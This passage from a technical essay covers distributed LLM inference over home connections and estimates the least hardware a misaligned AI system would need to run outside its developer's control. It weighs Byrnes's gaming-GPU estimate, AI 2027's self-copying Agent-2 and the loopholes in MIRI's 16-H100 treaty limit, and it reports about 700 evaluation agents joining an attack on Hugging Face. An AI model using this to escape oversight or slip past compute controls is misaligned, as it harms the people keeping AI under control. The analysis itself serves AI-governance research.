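The Llama results match the simple rule for hops. A 100-millisecond round trip takes about 50 milliseconds each way, and each token makes four one-way trips, from the user through three machines and back. That should add about 200 milliseconds per token, and the measured time rose by 200 milliseconds, from 437 to 637.

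Borzunov and colleagues concluded that pooling GPUs over the internet was about ten times as fast as offloading on one machine. For today's large mixture-of-experts models, one machine is faster. A server that computes the experts on its CPUs runs Kimi K2 at 22 tokens a second, while a chain of 16 gaming GPUs could not exceed 6 tokens a second, even if each hop took only 10 milliseconds.

### Systems since 2025

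Newer systems mainly try to reduce the number of hops and hide their delay. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) ran Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on seven gaming GPUs in separate data centres about 10 milliseconds apart. Its software puts as many layers as possible on each GPU, because an extra stage adds more delay than it saves in computation. In one test with conversations from ChatGPT users, the average delay was 37.6 milliseconds, presumably per token, since a complete answer would take much longer. That would mean about 27 tokens a second for each copy.

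Chen and colleagues built BloomBee, an extension of Petals designed to maximise total output. They ran a 30-billion-parameter Llama model on three machines, each with one RTX 5090, using a batch of 32 requests. Network communication took 18 percent of the time when the machines were in a data centre, and 57 percent, more than the GPUs spent on computation, when they were in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania.

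With the links restricted to 20 Mbit/s, BloomBee produced 67 tokens a second across 32 requests, or about two per request. This was 1.76 times Petals' output. BloomBee splits the batch so that GPUs can keep working during network delays, as DeepSeek's service does, and compresses the data without loss. It can also move the KV cache into ordinary memory, so that fewer GPUs can hold the same model. On the slowest links, using two GPUs instead of three in this way raised output by 22 percent because it removed a network hop.

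Speculative decoding helps more over the internet than inside a data centre, because each accepted token saves a trip through the whole chain. At three tokens per pass, the ten-hop chain would produce 6 tokens a second instead of 2. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) found that the best draft length was seven tokens on a local network and ten with a delay of 100 milliseconds per hop.

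The drafts also increase the data sent on each hop, which matters when many copies share the chain. If computing time is negligible, Chen and colleagues' formula for the minimum link speed at which drafting saves time becomes:

minimum link speed = copies × (tokens drafted − tokens accepted) × data per token ÷ ((tokens accepted − 1) × delay per hop)

With eight tokens drafted, three accepted, 14 KB per token and 50 milliseconds per hop, drafting needs about 6 Mbit/s for one copy and about 180 Mbit/s for 32. A home connection is therefore fast enough for drafting to help one copy but not a large batch. BloomBee turned drafting off in its tests at 500 Mbit/s and below. *WANSpec* (2026) moves only part of the drafting to a distant data centre. Machines on both sides duplicate some of the drafting so that they wait less for each other.

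In 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect released software for running models in stages over public networks, and a few weeks later began using it to generate training data. Its configuration for DeepSeek-R1 allowed either one server with eight H200s or two linked servers with eight A100s or H100s each. These are data-centre machines, and using at most two keeps the number of hops very low. The Petals, Parallax and BloomBee tests used gaming GPUs or similar hardware, but their models had at most 176 billion parameters. The speeds given here for the example model on a long chain are therefore calculations, and real speeds would probably be lower.

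### Long inputs and machines that drop out

Long inputs are a much bigger problem over home connections than on a single server. For 100,000 input tokens, each machine must send 1.4 GB to the next, which takes about three minutes at 60 Mbit/s. The machines can send the data in pieces so that the hops overlap, but the whole input still takes more than three minutes. If the machines keep the cache, a step with 1,100 new tokens takes about two seconds per hop.

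Faster links would not remove the wait for the first output token. *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?* (2026) models a system that reads the input in one data centre and writes the output in another, with a 400-gigabit link between them. For a 128,000-token input, the wait is about 44 seconds, of which computation takes 37 and moving the cache takes seven.

Long chains also break often. If each of 32 machines dropped out once a day on average, the chain would lose one every 45 minutes, along with that machine's part of the KV cache. Restarting from the beginning works only for short texts. Borzunov and colleagues simulated failures with a small BLOOM model split into four stages. When one transfer in 1,000 failed, restarting cut the speed for a 1,024-token text from 15.5 to 0.48 tokens a second. Such a text takes about 4,000 transfers, so each attempt had less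 than a 2 percent chance of finishing.

Petals avoids restarts by keeping a copy of everything the user's machine has sent to each stage. When a machine fails, another one that holds the same layers receives those past inputs and rebuilds the missing cache. In the same test, this method slowed only from 10.7 to 7.8 tokens a second. It requires at least two machines for every part of the model, which doubles the minimum hardware, and recovery takes longer as the context grows. For a copy with 100,000 tokens of context, the past inputs for one stage come to 1.4 GB, which take another three minutes to send over a home connection.

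## The least hardware a misaligned system would need

Some AI safety researchers worry that a misaligned system, one with goals its developer did not intend, could keep running outside the developer's control. This would not take much hardware, since one server with ordinary memory and two gaming GPUs can run a trillion-parameter model. But the system might accomplish very little on that server.

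Researchers who estimate the minimum often use different thresholds. One is enough memory to hold the model's weights, which it needs to run at all. Another is enough bandwidth for one copy to finish a task about as fast as a person would. A third is enough hardware to run the number of copies the system would need to matter against developers, governments and rival AI systems with far more computing power. The earlier formulas give the hardware for the first two thresholds when the model's size is known. The number of copies in the third depends on what the system is trying to do, and estimates range from one to hundreds of millions.

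### Running at human pace on 16 H100s

Sixteen H100s can hold the example model's 8-bit weights with 280 GB left over, enough for 28 copies with 100,000 tokens of context each. Eight H100s can hold the weights at 4 bits, with room for five to eight copies after overheads. The server with ordinary memory could run one copy at roughly 14 tokens a second.

At the chips' rated bandwidth, each of the 28 copies produces at most 42 tokens a second, five times Epoch AI's estimate of the speed of human thought (8.4 tokens a second). But on software tasks, GPT-5 used 28 to 280 tokens for every second a skilled person would have worked. A copy that needed as many tokens would work at 0.15 to 1.5 times the person's speed.

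Running fewer copies makes each one faster. A copy with all 16 chips to itself could reach about 390 tokens a second by Erdil's equation, or 1.4 to 14 times human pace on the same software tasks. Real systems run slower than the equation predicts, but eight newer B200s have served a 744-billion-parameter model to one user at 340 tokens a second. So 16 H100s are probably enough for at least one copy of the example model to keep up with a person.

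The 28 copies that fit in memory use only 0.4 percent of the chips' peak arithmetic, so counting copies by FLOP/s gives far too many for a cluster this small. Dividing the chips' peak by the arithmetic of a copy that writes 40 tokens a second gives 8,000 copies, or 400 to 1,200 at a more realistic utilisation of 5 to 15 percent. The estimates by Epoch AI, Davidson and Dean of how many copies 1,000 H100e can run would scale down to between 70 and 180. Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s per brain gives 32, but this is close to 28 only by coincidence, because his figure doesn't account for memory.

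Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* converts the cluster's output into human-equivalents in two ways, one based on thinking speed and the other on GPT-5's token use on software tasks.

| 16 H100s with the 8-bit example model | Copies | Tokens/s for each copy | Tokens a day | People, by thinking speed | People, by GPT-5's tokens on software tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000-token contexts, rated bandwidth | 28 | 42 | 100 million | 420 | 13–130 |
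| 100,000-token contexts, 30% of rated bandwidth | 28 | 13 | 30 million | 130 | 4–38 |
| 10,000-token contexts, rated bandwidth | 280 | 42 | 1 billion | 4,200 | 130–1,300 |

The second row uses the share of rated bandwidth that Epoch AI inferred from test runs on newer Nvidia chips, so it is only a rough guide to H100s. At 13 tokens a second, a copy would still write faster than humans can think, but much more slowly than the 35 tokens a second that Epoch AI assumes users expect. Drafting tokens in advance could roughly double the speed.

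The software column better indicates what an independent system could do. Longer contexts would lower the figures in both columns, since 16 H100s have room for only two agents that each use a million tokens of context.

### The case for a single gaming GPU

The lowest estimate for a human-level system comes from *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023). Byrnes considers an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can do original science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could. To allow time for engineering, he estimates the hardware it would need three years after the method for building it became widely known.

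He gave a 75 percent chance that a single high-end gaming PC from January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU, could run such a system at human speed. He gave an 85 percent chance that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or faster.

Byrnes treats the brain's computation as an upper limit on what the system would need and checks whether the RTX 4090 can match it. To work out the arithmetic required, he estimates that 10^13 to 10^14 signals pass through the brain's synapses (the connections between neurons) each second. He counts one FLOP per signal, the low end of Carlsmith's range of 1 to 100.

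Byrnes then argues that software could run the brain's learning method directly, without simulating neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster directly than by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator. He thinks running the method directly might reduce the computation by a factor of 100, though he says he gives no justification for the number. He therefore considers 10^14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper limit. The RTX 4090 reaches 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, slightly below that limit.

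Byrnes estimates the memory needed by starting from GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. He guesses that it would compress to about 100 GB and that it holds 100 times as much information about language and general knowledge as a person does. A person's knowledge of this kind would then take about 1 GB. He thinks it occupies roughly a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which suggests about 10 GB for the whole cortex. As a cross-check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would end up with about 10 GB. The RTX 4090 reads memory at 1,000 GB/s, so it could read all 10 GB in a hundredth of a second.

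#### Byrnes's corrections

In June 2024 Byrnes added two corrections. One concerned people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimates that storing this would take about 3 GB as compressed text, and possibly much more. He raised his limit on what a brain stores from 10 GB to 100 GB.

An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, so it could not hold 100 GB, and at its rated bandwidth it could read that much only ten times a second. Byrnes's conclusion then depends more heavily on his claim that a person uses only a small part of what they know in any one thought. Mixture-of-experts models also use only a small part of their weights at a time, 5 percent per token in the example model. A PC could keep the unused weights in ordinary memory, though it would run the model more slowly.

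Byrnes's other correction was that he had confused the information a system stores with the capacity it needs to learn. He now thinks a learning system keeps track of a vast number of hypotheses about the world, nearly all of them wrong, in case evidence for one of them builds up. He believes a human-level system would have to keep learning while it runs, so it could not discard all of these hypotheses. He guesses that less than 1 percent of the brain's signals serve this purpose and that the rest would work with a much smaller, compressed store. He kept both of his headline probabilities, saying his other guesses left enough margin to absorb the change.

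#### Objections to the estimate

A commenter on the post argued that memory bandwidth would raise the requirement to about 100 RTX 4090s. The commenter estimated that an efficient version of the brain's network needs to read about one byte per operation, or 10^14 bytes a second, while one card reads 10^12. The commenter granted that the brain's knowledge might compress to a small size. But a compressed model takes more computation to use, so an efficient circuit would be much larger than the information in it.

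Another commenter assumed one byte for each of 68 trillion synapses. On that assumption, 17 H100s would be enough to do the arithmetic, but the 68 TB of weights would fill the memory of 850 H100s.

Byrnes replied to the compression argument by comparing the brain with GPT-3. He estimates that one forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes about 3 × 10^11 FLOP. The language areas of the cortex would use about ten times as much in the 0.3 seconds he allows for a thought. If the brain's enormous number of synapses were a way to save computation, he would expect it to use less than GPT-3. The comparison is loose, because it assumes that one pass through GPT-3 accomplishes about as much as one human thought.

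His largest doubt is that researchers might miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and make up for it with far more hardware. In that case, his estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more.

Current models can't settle whether the estimate is right, because Byrnes is confident that a system as able as von Neumann would need important new ideas. The smallest of the seven open models compared earlier, GLM-5.3-Flash, has 320 billion parameters and scores only four points below the best of the seven. Its 4-bit weights take up at least 160 GB, which requires at least seven RTX 4090s. Good models are therefore getting smaller, but none that fits on one gaming GPU comes close to von Neumann's ability.

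### Models too large for a personal computer

Researchers who expect the first human-level systems to be developed from today's language models tend to assume much larger systems. Byrnes cites a Metaculus forecast in which 108 people gave a median estimate of 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for a system at human parity, five years after the first demonstration of one. That equals the peak 8-bit throughput of 150 H100s, and Byrnes considers the estimate at least 3,000 times too high. He suggests that the forecasters may have been thinking of a less capable system, which developers might build by scaling up a language model.

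The AI 2027 scenario has the most detailed assumptions. Its leading model of early 2027 has 10 trillion dense-equivalent parameters, which would fill the memory of 63 H100s at 4 bits per parameter, or 125 at 8 bits. A mixture-of-experts model that took as much compute to run would have more weights and need more chips to hold them.

*Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'*, a review of the scenario, questions a passage in which a model called Agent-2 could survive and copy itself without human help. The reviewer objects that Agent-2 seems to need so much computing power that only a few servers could host it, and that their administrators would surely notice. A commenter on the review agrees that Agent-2 "couldn't run on personal computers" but thinks that many servers would be large enough. The fictional developer has about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power and could run around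 a million copies, so the commenter concludes that one copy needs roughly a ten-millionth of the world's AI chips.

This calculation gives the average hardware per copy, which is much less than the minimum needed to run one. Dean forecast 40 million H100e for the end of 2026, and a ten-millionth of that is four H100s. Those would have 320 GB of memory, but Agent-2's weights take up 5,000 GB even at 4 bits. The average is low because each of the developer's instances serves dozens or hundreds of copies with one set of weights. An outside operator would have to hold all the weights in memory to run one copy, so the minimum is about 16 times the participant's figure.

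The number of copies rises quickly with hardware beyond that minimum. With Dean's cache of 25 GB per copy, 64 H100s could hold four copies, and 128 could hold about 200. The participant's conclusion may still be right, because 64 H100s are only about two millionths of the mid-2026 stock.

The minimum hardware in the scenario also shrinks quickly. By the end of 2027, better algorithms reduce its most capable model to 2 trillion parameters, which take up 1 TB at 4 bits. That would fit on 16 H100s but would still take 42 RTX 4090s. AI 2027 and Byrnes therefore differ partly in timing, since the scenario describes the first systems of their kind and Byrnes describes what engineers could achieve after several years of work on efficiency.

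Byrnes also doubts that the first human-level system has to be enormous. Researchers run far more experiments on small clusters than on the largest ones, so a start-up or university group might discover a better method and develop it with the hardware it already has. Since 2020, the most capable language models have come from developers with very large clusters, which counts against this view but is weaker evidence about a method that nobody has found yet.

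### MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for such a halt, with a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for runs above 10^22.

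The draft would also require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, or more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. The draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if the chips work together on the same job. Three servers of eight H100s in one building would exceed the limit.

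Scher and colleagues give several reasons for choosing 16:

- At 8 bits and half of peak speed, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. Owners of unmonitored chips could reach the level that requires approval, but it would be impractical for them to reach the banned level.
- Training on that scale is probably low-risk as long as a ban on research into better AI methods is also in force.
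- Few individuals would be affected, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Clusters get harder to find as they get smaller. Scher and colleagues expect that authorities could probably locate clusters of 10,000 chips easily but might find it quite difficult below 100.

They add that the coalition might later have to cut the limit, for example to eight.

All four reasons concern training or enforcement, and the limit would do little to prevent inference. An owner could legally keep 16 H100s outside the monitored sites and run 28 copies of the example model on them, or about 70 with 4-bit weights. The drafters acknowledge that their framework focuses on training. They argue that governments have to act before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, because controls on inference would have to be more invasive. They also accept that governments can't feasibly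 stop people from using models whose weights are already public, so the draft limits only large modifications to them.

The drafters included the memory limit to prevent unauthorised distributed training, but it restricts inference more than the limit on computing power does. Without it, an owner could have 106 H20s, whose combined arithmetic speed is just under that of 16 H100s. Together they have about 10 TB of memory, enough for some 900 copies of the example model with 100,000 tokens of context each. With the memory limit, the owner could have only 13 H20s, which would hold 24 copies. No cluster within the limit could keep more than 28 copies and their 8-bit weights in accelerator memory.

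Lowering the limit would reduce the number of copies but not prevent inference. If the coalition halved both numbers, to eight H100e and 640 GB, the example model would no longer fit at 8 bits, but five to eight copies would fit at 4 bits. At four H100e and 320 GB, the example model would not fit at all, but GLM-5.3-Flash would. GLM-5.3-Flash scores higher than Mistral Large 4, the model closest to the example. The limit also counts only accelerator memory, so it would not cover servers that keep the weights in ordinary memory.

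Scher and colleagues propose a research ban partly because the minimum falls over time. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability drops threefold a year. Without the ban, the coalition would have to lower the size limit on unmonitored clusters at the same rate to keep the same protection, and consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. A limit of 16 H100s would fall below one H100 in three years.

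### How many copies would matter

The developer in AI 2027 runs hundreds of thousands of copies, but Byrnes assumes that very few would be enough to do great harm. He thinks that one or a few systems able to do science at von Neumann's level could probably cause a catastrophe such as a new pandemic. He argues that this kind of harm depends on a system reaching a certain level of ability, even if others have much more capable systems. Large institutions might fail to use their advantage because they can't coordinate, attack is easier than defence, or they aren't trying. He compares this with governments' failure to ban research that makes pathogens more dangerous. He thinks capable people and powerful institutions are mostly not working on that problem, and the few that try are failing.

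Scher and colleagues likewise argue that the danger depends on both the absolute number of unmonitored chips and their share of the world total. They expect some new technologies to favour attackers. Even where defence eventually wins, they think there will probably be a period when AI systems can carry out attacks that other AI systems have not had time to guard against.

Critics who see small rogue groups as a lesser danger think a group's share of hardware matters most. In their view, a system with a few dozen copies would have to improve as fast as the leading developers with a tiny fraction of their hardware, while people tried to shut it down. The gap has been widening. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Compared with a group running on 16 H100s, OpenAI had about 6,400 times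 as much hardware at the end of 2023 and 106,000 times as much at the end of 2025.

The gap in output is probably larger than the gap in chips, because a small cluster uses its chips less efficiently. Epoch AI's estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day for OpenAI in October 2025 is about 190,000 times what 16 H100s would produce with the example model, but OpenAI used only 30,000 times as many chips to serve its users. Part of this difference comes from OpenAI's shorter contexts, and Epoch AI's estimate may include some input tokens, which take less computation than output tokens.

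A small group would also struggle to build a better successor. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Under their assumptions about speed, 16 H100s would need eight years for this, not counting the experiments that come before a successful run. The group could modify an existing model much sooner, since a run of 10^22 FLOP would take about a week on the same hardware. A threefold yearly gain from better algorithms would help, but large developers would benefit from the same gains or larger ones.

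The table shows the hardware needed to run different numbers of copies of the example model at about 40 tokens a second with 100,000 tokens of context. The third column assumes separate instances of 16 H100s, and the last assumes clusters of several hundred H100s, which are about 4.5 times as efficient.

| Comparison | Copies | H100s in separate 16-chip instances | H100s in large clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
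| "One or a few" systems, Byrnes | 1–28 | 16 | – |
| Anthropic's agents on one internal platform, August 2026 | 30,000 | 17,000 | 3,800 |
| Leading developer's research copies in AI 2027, early 2027 | 300,000 | 170,000 | 38,000 |
| Karnofsky's copies from one training cluster | 320 million | 180 million | 41 million |

Reaching Karnofsky's number with the example model would take more than the 31 million H100e that companies had sold by mid-2026, even in large clusters. Matching one company's internal agents would take thousands of chips. A group with 16 H100s therefore could not come close to competing with a leading developer at research, and the critics' argument is strong on this point.

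It is weaker for harm that doesn't require winning a competition. According to METR's investigation, about 700 agents from an OpenAI evaluation joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That is 25 times as many copies as 16 H100s could run with long contexts.

The critics also argue that if developers' models are misaligned, the developers will run many misaligned copies themselves and give them sensitive work such as designing the next model. Those copies would have the developer's chips and the access that comes with the job, so a few dozen copies running elsewhere would add little to the danger. The critics add that a world able to make developers slow down could also restrict a small group of rogue copies.

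But a slowdown might also help a misaligned system. Developers who obeyed it would stop improving their models, while a system outside their control could keep improving itself and reduce its disadvantage over time. This depends on how much the system could improve on so little hardware. The eight-year training time suggests that progress would be slow unless it found much better methods. Scher and colleagues' combination of a research ban and a hardware limit would make such methods harder to find, but only for people and systems that the ban can reach.

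Both sides also make assumptions about how capable the system is. Most critics accept that a system far more capable than people could be very dangerous outside its developer's control, but their argument is about systems around human level. Byrnes's standard, von Neumann, is at the top of the human range. If the first systems to reach it need 100 times as many tokens per task as GPT-5 did, 16 H100s running a model the size of the example would do the work of between 0.1 and 1.3 such people. A few copies at that level could then take months to do work that a large research group would finish in days.

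Gundlach and colleagues attribute a threefold yearly gain to better algorithms. At that rate, the same chips would do ten times as much after about two years, giving the group the equivalent of 1 to 13 top scientists, close to what Byrnes considers enough. Every other operator would gain as much from the same algorithms, so the group's share of the world's capacity would not grow.
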